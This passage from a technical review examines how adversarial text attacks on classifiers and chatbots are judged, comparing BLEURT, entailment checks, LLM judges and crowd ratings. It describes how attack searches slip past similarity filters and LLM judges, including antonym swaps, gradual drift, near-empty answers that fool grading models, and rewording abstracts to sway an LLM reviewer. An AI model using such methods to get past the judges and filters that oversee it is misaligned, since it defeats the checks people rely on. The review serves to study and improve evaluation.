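The organisers then had people check one of the fifteen scenarios, in which a classifier decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. They drew 100 successful attacks at random from each team, for a total of 600 pairs. One participant and one organiser judged each pair, with the differences highlighted, and chose one of three labels: the altered text preserves the meaning, changes it or makes no sense. Under the instructions, a changed name, place or year counted as a change of meaning. Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A third annotator judged the pairs on which the first two disagreed, and if all three chose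 different labels, the label given with the highest confidence was used.

Agreement between the original two annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Half the annotators came from the competing teams, which isn't ideal, but an organiser also judged each pair.

| Team | Main changes | Average BLEURT score | Share that preserved the meaning |
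|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| TextTrojaners | words replaced or removed | 0.84 | 7% |
| OpenFact | words replaced, inserted or merged | 0.82 | 11% |
| MMU_NLP | look-alike characters, some replaced words | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters, split words | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | words replaced | 0.68 | 14% |

A threshold of 0.80 on these averages would accept TextTrojaners and OpenFact, whose texts rarely kept the meaning, and reject MMU_NLP, whose texts nearly always did. The scores of individual pairs might separate good texts from bad within one team's output, but across teams BLEURT is close to useless here, mainly because it handles unusual spelling poorly. For example, replacing the letter "l" with the digit "1" gives BLEURT an unfamiliar string, even though a reader still sees the same word.

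The documentation for CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* lists 680 final labels instead of 600: 318 for preserved meaning, 246 for changed meaning and 116 for nonsense. It doesn't explain the extra 80, but they hardly affect the overall share of preserved meaning, which is 47% in the documentation and 48% according to the percentages in the table.

### OpenFact's 11% and 15%

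OpenFact won the automatic ranking. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* that they tried several existing attacks, modified some of them and kept whichever scored best. For the fact-checking data, this was CLARE, which fooled the classifier on every text while changing only about 3 characters in 100. Its average BLEURT score was 0.82, but human judges found that only 11 of the 100 sampled texts preserved the meaning.

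The paper compares that 0.11 with automatic scores of 0.68 to 0.86. The range covers all five domains and two attack methods, though, while the human verdicts cover fact checking alone. The like-for-like comparison is 0.82 against 0.11. (The two numbers aren't on the same scale, since one is an average degree of similarity and the other a share of texts.)

The team also inspected some of its own altered texts. About half of the changes introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, such as changing the claim that the film Grease "did not have a soundtrack" to say it "did include a soundtrack". Another 10% lost or added information, switched to French or made no sense. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

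The 15% is the team's own estimate for single changes, in a subset whose size the paper doesn't give, while the 11% comes from the organisers' procedure for whole texts. A text with several changes keeps its meaning only if every change is harmless. The subset probably also included domains other than fact checking, since one of the team's examples, "Stay safe when you return to work", doesn't look like a claim to be checked. The gap could also be due to chance, because an observed 11% in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 19%.

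Lewoniewski and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between BLEURT and the annotators. BLEURT may be less sensitive than people. The gap may also arise because BLEURT splits long texts into sentences, scores each pair of sentences and averages the results, whereas the annotators judged the text as a whole.

The effect of averaging is easy to calculate. The texts in the competition have about six sentences on average. Suppose that five are untouched and score 1, and that the altered sentence scores 0.4. The average is then 5.4/6, or 0.90. If the altered sentence scores 0, the average is still 0.83. In general, when one sentence out of n has the score b and the rest score 1,

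average = 1 − (1 − b)/n

So a threshold of 0.80 can never reject a six-sentence text in which only one sentence has changed. Some of OpenFact's results fit this pattern. Against the same type of classifier, one of its methods averaged 0.86 on full news articles and 0.68 on single sentences from the propaganda data, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

The team concludes that most of the meaning of a complete text survived, which is true by volume. But a fact-checking classifier has to decide whether the evidence supports a particular claim. If the claim is now that Teck was a maid, evidence about an athlete no longer supports it, and the classifier is correct to change its answer.

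Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would stop unchanged sentences from hiding a changed one. It would also cause more false rejections, because one sentence split in two, or one unusual spelling, could make a faithful text fail. Both methods require a threshold, and *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the BODEGA score, acknowledges that finding the acceptable amount of change for each task would take an annotation study.

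### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts in a fixed order and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To use such a model as a semantic consistency check, one runs it twice, with the order reversed the second time, and accepts the altered text only if both answers are "entailment". The pair of answers also says something about what kind of change took place, which a similarity score can't do. Take the original sentence "The red car hit a fence":

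| Altered text | Original entails altered | Altered entails original |
|---|---|---|
| The red automobile struck a fence | yes | yes |
| The car hit a fence | yes | no |
| The red car hit a wooden fence | no | yes |
| The blue car hit a fence | no | no |
| The red car didn't hit a fence | no | no |

This is what the test should return, but actual models make mistakes, and some changes need fewer mistakes than others to get through. If an attacker deletes a detail, the original really does entail the altered text, so one wrong answer in the other direction produces a false acceptance. If an attacker changes red to blue, the model has to be wrong in both directions. This gives only limited extra protection, because a model that misses the colour change in one direction is likely to miss it in the other.

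Requiring entailment in both directions also raises the number of false rejections. A model that wrongly denies entailment 5% of the time, independently in each direction, rejects nearly 10% of faithful rewordings. The problem is worse for long texts, because one text entails another only if it supports everything the other says. A single doubtful sentence can therefore cause the whole text to be rejected. Averaging sentence scores has the opposite problem, because a sentence whose meaning has changed can go undetected when the others score well.

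In practice, people who build entailment tests take entailment to mean roughly what an ordinary reader would infer from the words. Strict logic doesn't quite work as a standard, because any two mathematical truths entail each other: neither can be true while the other is false. Yet "7 is a prime number" is not a paraphrase of "12 is half of 24".

Entailment tests are hard to apply to questions, which are neither true nor false. One common solution is to treat two questions as equivalent if a complete answer to either is also a complete answer to the other. By this standard, asking for p in 24 = 2p and asking which number gives 24 when doubled are the same question. A standard entailment model, trained on statements, may handle such pairs badly. A language model can apply the definition from written instructions, and most recent attacks on chatbots use one this way.

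### SECA's yes-or-no judge

If an attack changes 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p, a chatbot that answers 8 is right, so its answer is not evidence of hallucination. Liang and colleagues therefore require equivalence instead of similarity. Their judge, GPT-4.1-Mini, returns 1 only if all five conditions hold: two-way entailment, nothing added, nothing essential left out, the same meaning and the same correct answer. If entailment holds in both directions, the other four should follow, so they mainly spell out the first condition for the model. The only substantive addition is an allowance for rewordings that use information from the answer options.

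The condition that the correct answer stay the same is weak by itself. Changing 24 = 2p to 36 = 3p produces a different question whose answer is still 12. The condition does catch a change to 24 = 3p, and the judge only has to check whether 12 still works because the prompt includes the original's answer. A deployed filter usually wouldn't have that answer, so it would have to solve both questions and might make the same mistake as the chatbot it was protecting.

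To test the judge, Liang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two volunteers who had at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering and could look things up. They report the following agreement:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.865 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Annotator B | 0.808 | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.629 |

The recall of 1 means that the judge accepted every pair that the annotator accepted. The precision means that annotator A rejected 23% of the pairs the judge accepted, and annotator B rejected 32%.

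The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but all these figures fit a sample of 52 or a multiple of it. If there were 52, the judge accepted 31, of which A accepted 24 and B accepted 21. The judge therefore accepted 7 of the 28 pairs that A considered different in meaning, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and 10 of the 31 that B considered different, a rate of 32%.

The share of the judge's acceptances that are wrong in an actual attack depends on both these rates and the share of rewordings it receives that are faithful. Suppose it accepts 25% of questions whose meaning has changed and never rejects a faithful one. If 90 out of 100 rewordings are faithful, it accepts those 90 and two or three bad ones. If only 20 are faithful, it accepts those 20 and 20 of the other 80, so half of its acceptances are wrong.

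SECA's headline figures look far better than this, with the attack succeeding on 80% of questions against one small Llama model at an equivalence error of 0.00. But the same judge both filters the rewordings and measures the error. An attack that outputs only texts its judge has accepted will score at or near zero when that judge marks them again, whether or not a person would consider them equivalent to the originals.

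A series of rewordings printed in the paper starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The answer is presumably the same, but "wild" has become "historical", and the question has lost an essential part. The search keeps only candidates that pass the judge, so the final version seems to have passed despite this loss.

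The judge might still make false rejections on other kinds of text. It rejected 96% to 98% of the outputs of a rival attack that appends strings of nonsense characters to the question. Many readers would ignore the nonsense and still understand the question. In their own overview, Liang and colleagues mark such texts as sometimes keeping their meaning.

### Scores from 1 to 10

*From Insight to Exploit* asks its judge for a similarity score from 1 to 10 and lets the attacker choose the threshold. An attacker who wants a looser match can lower it, which SECA's yes-or-no answer doesn't allow. As the judge, GPT-4o handled a blatant reversal well, giving the sentences about the successful and failed project a 1, whereas BERTScore had given them 0.96.

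The ten-step scale is coarser in practice. Llama-3-70B, the other model in the study, never used 3, 4 or 5. It gave 1 or 2 to texts it considered different and 6 or more to those it considered similar, so thresholds of 3 and 6 would have the same effect. The paper set the threshold at 6 for Llama and at 7 for GPT-4o, whose scores were more stable.

Attack success rates at two thresholds give some idea of what the setting does:

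| Data | GPT-4o, threshold 5 | GPT-4o, threshold 7 | Llama-3-70B, threshold 5 | Llama-3-70B, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts | 48% | 52% | 63% | 41% |
| Hate speech | 95% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
| Fake news | 71% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A stricter threshold should make an attack harder, and in most rows of the table it does. The two small rises for GPT-4o come from variation between runs, which is considerable. For example, the paper's main results, also at a threshold of 7, are 75% for toxic comments and 65% for fake news, about six points above the figures here. Only the drop for Llama on spam texts is clearly too large for this variation to explain.

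Much of the text that passed the judge had changed in meaning. Manual inspection showed that many of the spam messages altered by one version of the attack were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet Llama gave them high scores. Some of the altered fake news contained invented scenarios. In one printed example, the claim that a US congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company becomes the claim that he "supported" it, which is a weaker accusation and could be true even if the original is false.

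Altered hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. One tweet calls someone by an insult and rates them 6 out of 10, and the altered version replaces the insult with "this person". A high similarity score is understandable because the subject is the same. But most of what made the tweet offensive is gone, so a classifier that no longer labels it hate speech may well be right.

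Llama's scores are probably less reliable because, in most of these experiments, the same model rewords the text, scores the rewording and serves as the classifier under attack. If it misreads a passage as a classifier, it may misread it in the same way as a judge. For hate speech, Llama's average score was 7.7 out of 10, while the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the same pairs an average cosine of 0.10. Chiang and Lee found that the encoder measures meaning poorly, but it usually errs by scoring changed texts too high, so an average this low is reason to suspect that the rewordings changed the meaning.

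### Small edits and newer judges

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited. Five other workers labelled the sentiment about the food and the service in each original and edited review, and the models judged whether the sentiment about each was the same in both texts. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of workers on 92% of pairs, about as often as a single worker agreed with the majority of the other four. Qwen3-32B agreed on 77% to 84%, and most of its errors were reports of changes that the workers' labels didn't show.

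A language model can therefore match a crowd worker on this narrow question. The results differ when the judges have to accept or reject the whole edit. Humans labeled 83% of the edits correct. The judges rejected 84% of the incorrect edits, which raised the share of correct edits among those accepted to 94%, but they also rejected half of the correct ones.

Per 100 pairs, that works out as follows:

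| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 83 correct edits | about 42 | about 41 |
| 17 failed edits | about 3 | about 14 |

Not all of the 41 are mistakes, because the judges also considered fluency and other changes of meaning, which the workers' labels didn't cover. Still, the pattern is the reverse of SECA's, where the judge accepted everything the annotators accepted and a quarter or more of what they rejected. Discarding half the texts is acceptable when a researcher has plenty to choose from, but not when filtering other people's messages.

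The two models also missed different changes. Used alone, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of edits that changed the strength of a statement. When both models had to accept an edit, the share fell to 18% or less. A second judge helps if it misses different changes from the first, although each additional judge could also reject a faithful text.

Judges don't always repeat their own decisions. When the study presented accepted edits again in a different order, the judges accepted only 86% to 94% of them again. The texts were the same, so up to one acceptance in seven depended on presentation or chance.

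Repeated votes can expose some of this uncertainty. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a language model votes three times on whether two editing requests would lead to the same edit. A person who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed on 93 of 100 pairs (kappa 0.86). Agreement was 95% where the votes were unanimous, but the person agreed on only two of the four pairs with a split vote. Four pairs are too few to establish a rate, but sending split votes to a person still seems sensible and would have added very little work here. It wouldn't have caught the roughly five errors on which all three votes agreed.

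The wording of the prompt can also introduce errors. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses DeepSeek-v3.2 as a yes-or-no judge and includes worked examples in the instructions. One example tells the model to answer "no" when "She bought a red car yesterday" loses the word "red", because the colour is a critical detail. Another tells it to answer "yes" when "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "A cat is lying on a mat". The second change also loses a detail, since a cat lying on a mat may be awake, and two-way entailment would reject both changes. The examples therefore leave it unclear which details the judge should treat as critical.

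A language-model judge's scores also depend on how the prompt defines similarity, and a prompt that doesn't define it leaves the choice to the model. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) measures how language models score two documents that differ by a small change. The study compares its own prompt, which gives credit for a shared topic, with a standard set of instructions that rewards equivalence. For Gemma, an open model from Google, switching to the equivalence instructions lowered scores most for negated sentences, which makes sense because a negated sentence keeps the topic but reverses the claim.

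The gap between the scores for negation and those for another type of change depends on the model. In the same study, it was 37 points for GPT-4o and 5 points for the GPT-5.6 models. The documents all came from English Wikipedia, so the gaps may differ for contracts or medical notes. But a threshold chosen for one model can't be carried over to its successor without a new test.

All of these judges can compare the text with the original, which makes the task much easier. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to find real published errors without a trusted version, and its F1 was only 10.6% by sentence and 16.9% by word.

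The study that includes GPT-5.6, the newest model in these comparisons, measures how scores vary, not how often verdicts are wrong. The false acceptance and false rejection rates come from GPT-4.1-Mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, which are older or smaller. A stronger model may well do better on the same pairs, but its instructions would still need to say whether "a sleeping cat" and "a lying cat" count as having the same meaning.

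## What happens when an attacker searches against the filter

Researchers usually measure a filter's error rates on a fixed set of text pairs, and the filter judges each pair once. In an attack, if the filter rejects a candidate, the attack program tries another, and only candidates that pass can count as successes. A filter that is accurate on average can therefore give poor protection against a search.

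### Fifty tries

Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 5% of texts whose meaning has changed, and its errors on different texts are independent. It rejects one such text with probability 0.95 and 50 in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The chance that at least one of the 50 passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Fifty candidates is a modest number, since TextFooler lists up to 50 for a single word. To bring the 92% down to 5%, the filter could accept only about one in a thousand texts whose meaning has changed.

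In practice, a filter's errors aren't independent, which can help either the filter or the attacker. Candidates for the same sentence resemble one another, so a filter that catches one will probably catch the next. In the extreme case, where it accepts all the changed versions of a sentence or none of them, 50 tries are no better than one. But an attacker may also find a kind of text that the filter regularly misses and use it repeatedly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this for language models that grade answers to questions. GPT-4o, now an older model, accepted one type of near-empty answer up to 35% of the time.

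A search also tends to end close to the threshold. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) gives a spam example in which a nonsensical message works better against the classifier than a meaningful one. Its mathematical model of the spammer therefore includes a minimum cosine similarity to the original text, for instance 0.9, but the spammer still gains by going as far from the original as the limit allows. Hauser and colleagues noticed the same tendency in the four word-swap attacks they studied, which all favoured replacement words with low similarity scores. Their raters accepted such replacements least often.

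### Why changed texts can dominate the successes

Of the texts that pass the filter, those whose meaning has changed are the most likely to count as successful attacks, because a good classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose an attack program generates 1,000 faithful candidates and 4,000 with a changed meaning. The filter accepts 90% of the faithful candidates and 5% of the changed ones. The classifier misclassifies 2% of the faithful texts and changes its answer on half of the changed ones, for example because they really are negative reviews now.

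| | Candidates | Pass the filter | Also change the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning intact | 1,000 | 900 | 18 |
| Meaning changed | 4,000 | 200 | 100 |

The filter is right about 94% of the candidates, and 82% of the texts it accepts are faithful. But 100 of the 118 successes, or 85%, have a changed meaning. A better classifier raises this proportion. If the classifier errs on only 0.5% of faithful texts, four or five successes are genuine and the same 100 are false, and if it never errs, every success is due to a filter error.

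There is some evidence that real searches do this. Hauser and colleagues checked which class of Yelp reviews each word is most typical of. Of the words that TextFooler replaced, 73% were most typical of the correct class, compared with 45% of the replacements. For PWWS, the share fell from 75% to 34%. But TextFooler's replacements were also rare. The median replacement occurred 19 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 4,240 times for the median word it removed. A classifier that misclassifies a review because a word is unfamiliar has made a genuine mistake, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the successes are false.

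Hauser and colleagues used human ratings of single swaps to estimate how many successful attacks preserve meaning. Raters saw each swap in context and scored it from 1 to 7, where 5 meant they somewhat agreed that it preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5. If a text keeps its meaning only when every swap does, and the swaps are independent, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance (0.24²) of being valid, and one with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the numbers of swaps in the actual attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid by this estimate, as are slightly fewer of PWWS's, less than 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

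Hauser and colleagues think these estimates are too high, because people become less willing to accept a sentence as the changes add up. The estimates could also be too low, since good swaps may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms. Even if each text had only good swaps or only bad ones, the valid share for TextFooler would be around 24%.

### Attacking the similarity score with antonyms

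Morris attacked the similarity model alone, without a classifier, to find out how easily a search can fool the filter. The program looks for an altered text that scores above the threshold with at least three words replaced by their antonyms. It takes the antonyms from WordNet and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to reject those that are much less likely in context than the original word. Because few combinations work, it keeps several partly altered versions at each step.

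One original sentence says that a film "may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" but that young science fiction fans will leave in disgust. The altered version says that the film may displease those who hate such movies and that old fans will leave. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the pair a similarity score of 0.92. The earlier example of a false acceptance, in which seated men became women "standing down", scored 0.93. An ordinary synonym attack on the film sentence changed "however" to "still" and "disgust" to "horror". This version was much more faithful but scored only a little higher, at 0.96.

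Morris compared two filters, the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, by running two attacks at each of a range of thresholds. One attack used synonyms to fool a classifier while passing the filter, and the other used antonyms to fool the filter. Lowering the threshold makes both easier. A good filter allows many synonym attacks to succeed before it allows many antonym attacks to. Plotting the two success rates against each other gives a curve, and the score is the area under it divided by the product of the two highest success rates. In Morris's toy example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so the score is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. The best possible score is 1, and a filter that accepts all the antonym texts at a single threshold gets 0.

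| Data | Classifier | BERTScore | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | BERT | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SNLI (entailment) | ALBERT | 0.569 | 0.678 |
| SNLI (entailment) | DistilBERT | 0.575 | 0.721 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | BERT | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | ALBERT | 0.407 | 0.464 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | DistilBERT | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | BERT | 0.382 | 0.383 |
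| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | ALBERT | 0.388 | 0.427 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | DistilBERT | 0.448 | 0.466 |

The encoder did better in all nine cases, though each attack used only 100 texts and some of the differences are tiny. This is surprising because BERTScore had done better on a fixed set of 10,000 sentences altered with either synonyms or antonyms. It scored 0.710 at telling the two groups apart, compared with 0.635 for the encoder and 0.5 for guessing. Morris suspects that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words, whereas the attack had to change at least three.

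At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most successes in published attacks may be real mistakes by the classifier. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the antonym attack had the harder task: it needed three antonyms, while a single synonym might be enough. Also, no one checked whether the successful synonym attacks had preserved the meaning of the text, and WordNet synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of a word.

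Morris also cites the earlier study by Morris and colleagues as finding that people judged the meaning preserved about 65% of the time. But that study reports average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, with 3.28 for TextFooler. The 65% figure may come from dividing 3.28 by 5, which gives 0.656. The estimate by Hauser and colleagues has stronger evidence because it uses the share of swaps that people accepted.

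### Drifting away in small steps

A filter that compares each version only with the previous one lets small changes add up. TextFooler's sentence threshold, a cosine of 0.878, allows an angle of up to 28.6 degrees between the vectors of consecutive versions. In the worst case, two such steps put the vector 57 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.54, and three put it 86 degrees away, a cosine of 0.07.

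Accounts of TextFooler differ on this point, but Hauser and colleagues ran an implementation that used the previous version. They changed it to use the original, then tried other thresholds. The table gives attack success rates against BERT.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
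| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

As implemented, the sentence check lowered the attack's success rate by only four points on AG News and one on Yelp. With the comparison corrected and the threshold unchanged, the check lowered the rate by 64 points on AG News and 42 on Yelp.

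### TFAdjusted and its stricter filter

Morris and colleagues combined TextFooler's search with a much stricter filter and called the result TFAdjusted. They set the word threshold at 0.9 based on human ratings of word pairs. To choose the sentence threshold, they ran the attack at five values from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 altered texts from each. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the texts preserved the meaning. This is a sensible way to set a threshold because the raters saw texts that a search had already selected. The encoder was a version of BERT trained on sentence similarity, so its 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878. Finally, a rule-based program called LanguageTool rejected any text with new grammatical errors.

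Raters scored preservation of meaning from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree".

| Data | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

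The ratings rose to about the target of 4, and attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Individual texts can still fail even when the average is near 4.

A more thorough search hardly helped the attacker. When Morris and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with the same strict filter, the attack success rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the algorithm made over 100 times as many queries. Repeated tries help an attacker much less when the filter leaves few texts to try.

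They also removed one check at a time to see what each contributed:

| Check removed | Yelp | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Sentence similarity | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Word similarity | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |
| Grammar | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

(The MNLI figure with all checks in place is 14.3% here and 14.8% in the main results.) The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success on IMDB was 87.1%, slightly above TextFooler's original 85.0%, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. The sentence check was more useful on Rotten Tomatoes, where the average text has 20 words. That fits the earlier calculation, in which one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text.

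### What the grammar checker missed

Removing the grammar checker, LanguageTool, raised attack success by at most 1.8 points, perhaps partly because it caught few errors to begin with. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of TFAdjusted's swaps were verbs in the wrong form, so they tested LanguageTool on this kind of error. They took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed the verbs by a rule that always produces an ungrammatical sentence. They corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

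LanguageTool caught at most 22% of the corrupted verbs, assuming each report concerned a different one. Because one report is enough to reject a text, an attack that corrupts four verbs has a fair chance of being rejected, but one that corrupts a single verb will usually get through. Morris and colleagues report that 0% of TFAdjusted's texts contain new grammatical errors, but they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors, so the figure covers only errors that LanguageTool can find.

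The two kinds of filter also work badly together. Strict similarity thresholds favour inflected forms, which are often wrong verb forms. The grammar checker misses most of these errors, so the search ends up using changes that neither filter catches.

These successes can still expose a fault in the classifier. One of TFAdjusted's results changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and the classifier's rating of the review changes from negative to positive. The review still advises skipping, so the new rating is wrong. Chiang and Lee accept that such swaps reveal weaknesses in both the classifier and LanguageTool.

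### Sturdier models or lost paraphrases

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks once the altered texts have to preserve meaning and grammar. But attack success would also fall if the stricter filter rejected good paraphrases along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues raise this objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, which mark the points where people agree on average that meaning is preserved. Raters accepted some swaps with lower scores.

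A random sample of ten attacks on Rotten Tomatoes reviews gives some support to both readings. Eight succeeded with TextFooler's settings and failed with TFAdjusted's. In one of these, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", which is a different verdict on the film. In another, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film". Some readers would accept that as the same faint praise, but the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

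Hauser and colleagues' findings are still close to those of Morris and colleagues. Their strictest setting is looser than TFAdjusted's, yet it cut the attack's success rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Neither study counts the faithful texts that its filter rejected, so we don't know how much of the drop came from losing valid paraphrases. Both studies also test only word swaps. A classifier that withstands these may still fail on a thorough rewording, a question Morris and colleagues leave open. A filter of this kind would probably reject such a rewording for its low similarity score.

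### Searching against language-model judges

Similarity thresholds are still in use. The attack in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) rewords a scientific paper's abstract so that a language model acting as peer reviewer gives the paper a higher score. It discards rewordings that fall below a similarity threshold or read much less naturally than the original. Selection could distort the results here too, because an abstract that claims a little more than the original would deserve a higher score if the claim were true, and a similarity score may not reflect the difference.

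Replacing the similarity score with a language-model judge doesn't remove the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. The task is different from comparing meanings, but here too an attack can generate many candidates, up to 10,000 per request in one case, and count a success when the judge flags one. People checked 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

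Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the replies that the first judge had flagged. This understates their ordinary accuracy, because the selection leaves out all the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised as safe. But flagged replies are counted as successful attacks, so the reported success rates depend on how accurately judges classify them. Using several judges together didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

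*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction. The same calculation for TextFooler on AG News, using the 4% estimate from Hauser and colleagues, reduces the success rate from 85.0% to 3.4%.

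That figure is probably lower than what an attacker could achieve. The search stops at its first success, so it can end on a text whose meaning has changed before it finds one that preserves the meaning. With its strictest filter, the search by Hauser and colleagues succeeded on 7.5% of the same kind of news items, although some of those texts may also have changed in meaning.

For this reason, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged results for each request. With precision p and n independent results, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 22% precision, ten results would include a genuine one 92% of the time, but someone would still have to read them to find it.

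## Crowd workers who compare the two texts

Researchers need human readers to identify the genuine successes among an attack's results, and usually hire them on crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small tasks for small payments. Researchers used such workers' ratings to set TFAdjusted's thresholds and to estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, so any errors in the ratings affect both the thresholds and the estimate.

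### From recruitment to verdict

Morris and colleagues ran their check on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They accepted workers from the United States, Canada and Australia who had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate above 99%, and they limited how much each worker could contribute. They drew 100 successful attacks at random for each combination of attack and dataset.

Workers saw the original and the altered text side by side, in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. They then rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a five-point scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Ten workers rated each pair. Morris and colleagues propose that an altered text counts as preserving the meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("Agree").

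Each rating cost $0.06, so a pair with ten ratings cost 60 cents and a sample of 100 pairs cost $60. This is inexpensive for the researcher, but it pays careful workers poorly. Someone who reads two 200-word reviews in full, at 240 words a minute, needs 100 seconds and earns about $2.16 an hour. The highlighting makes the task faster, but a worker who reads only the highlighted words may not notice how they affect the meaning of the sentence.

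To measure agreement, Morris and colleagues counted how many of the ten workers chose the most common answer. The average was 5.09 for the original attacks and 5.6 for TFAdjusted's texts. Ten people picking answers at random would average about 3.8, so the workers agreed more than chance would produce, but not by much. The measure is strict because it treats "Agree" and "Strongly Agree" as different answers. If five workers choose each, the score is 5 even though all ten think the meaning is intact.

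An average can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose an attack changes a year, seven workers miss it and answer 5, and three notice it and answer 2. The average is 4.1, so the pair passes even though the three were right.

### Asking about similarity or about meaning

Many earlier studies asked workers how "similar" the two texts were, and Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form for this, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues think this question makes word-swap attacks look better than they are. The sentence about the "surprisingly sappy motorbike" shares 10 of its 13 words with the original, so a worker could reasonably call the two similar. A worker who is asked whether the changes preserve the meaning must consider how "baffling" and "motorbike" affect it.

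The argument is convincing, but Morris and colleagues didn't ask workers both questions about the same pairs, so we don't know how large the effect is. Hauser and colleagues also got much lower ratings than the papers that introduced the attacks, and they attribute the difference to both the question and how the texts were displayed. They suspect that people comparing two long documents that differ in a few words won't pay attention to the details.

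Workers can misread even a strict question. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They had apparently judged whether both words fit the same context. Opposites often do, which is also why they have similar word vectors. Hauser and colleagues added a note with an example to explain the difference between fitting the same context and having the same meaning. They also included test pairs with obvious answers ("good" and "bad", "help" and "hindrance", "sofa" and "couch", "seldom" and "rarely") and rejected workers who gave strange answers.

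### Single swaps with and without context

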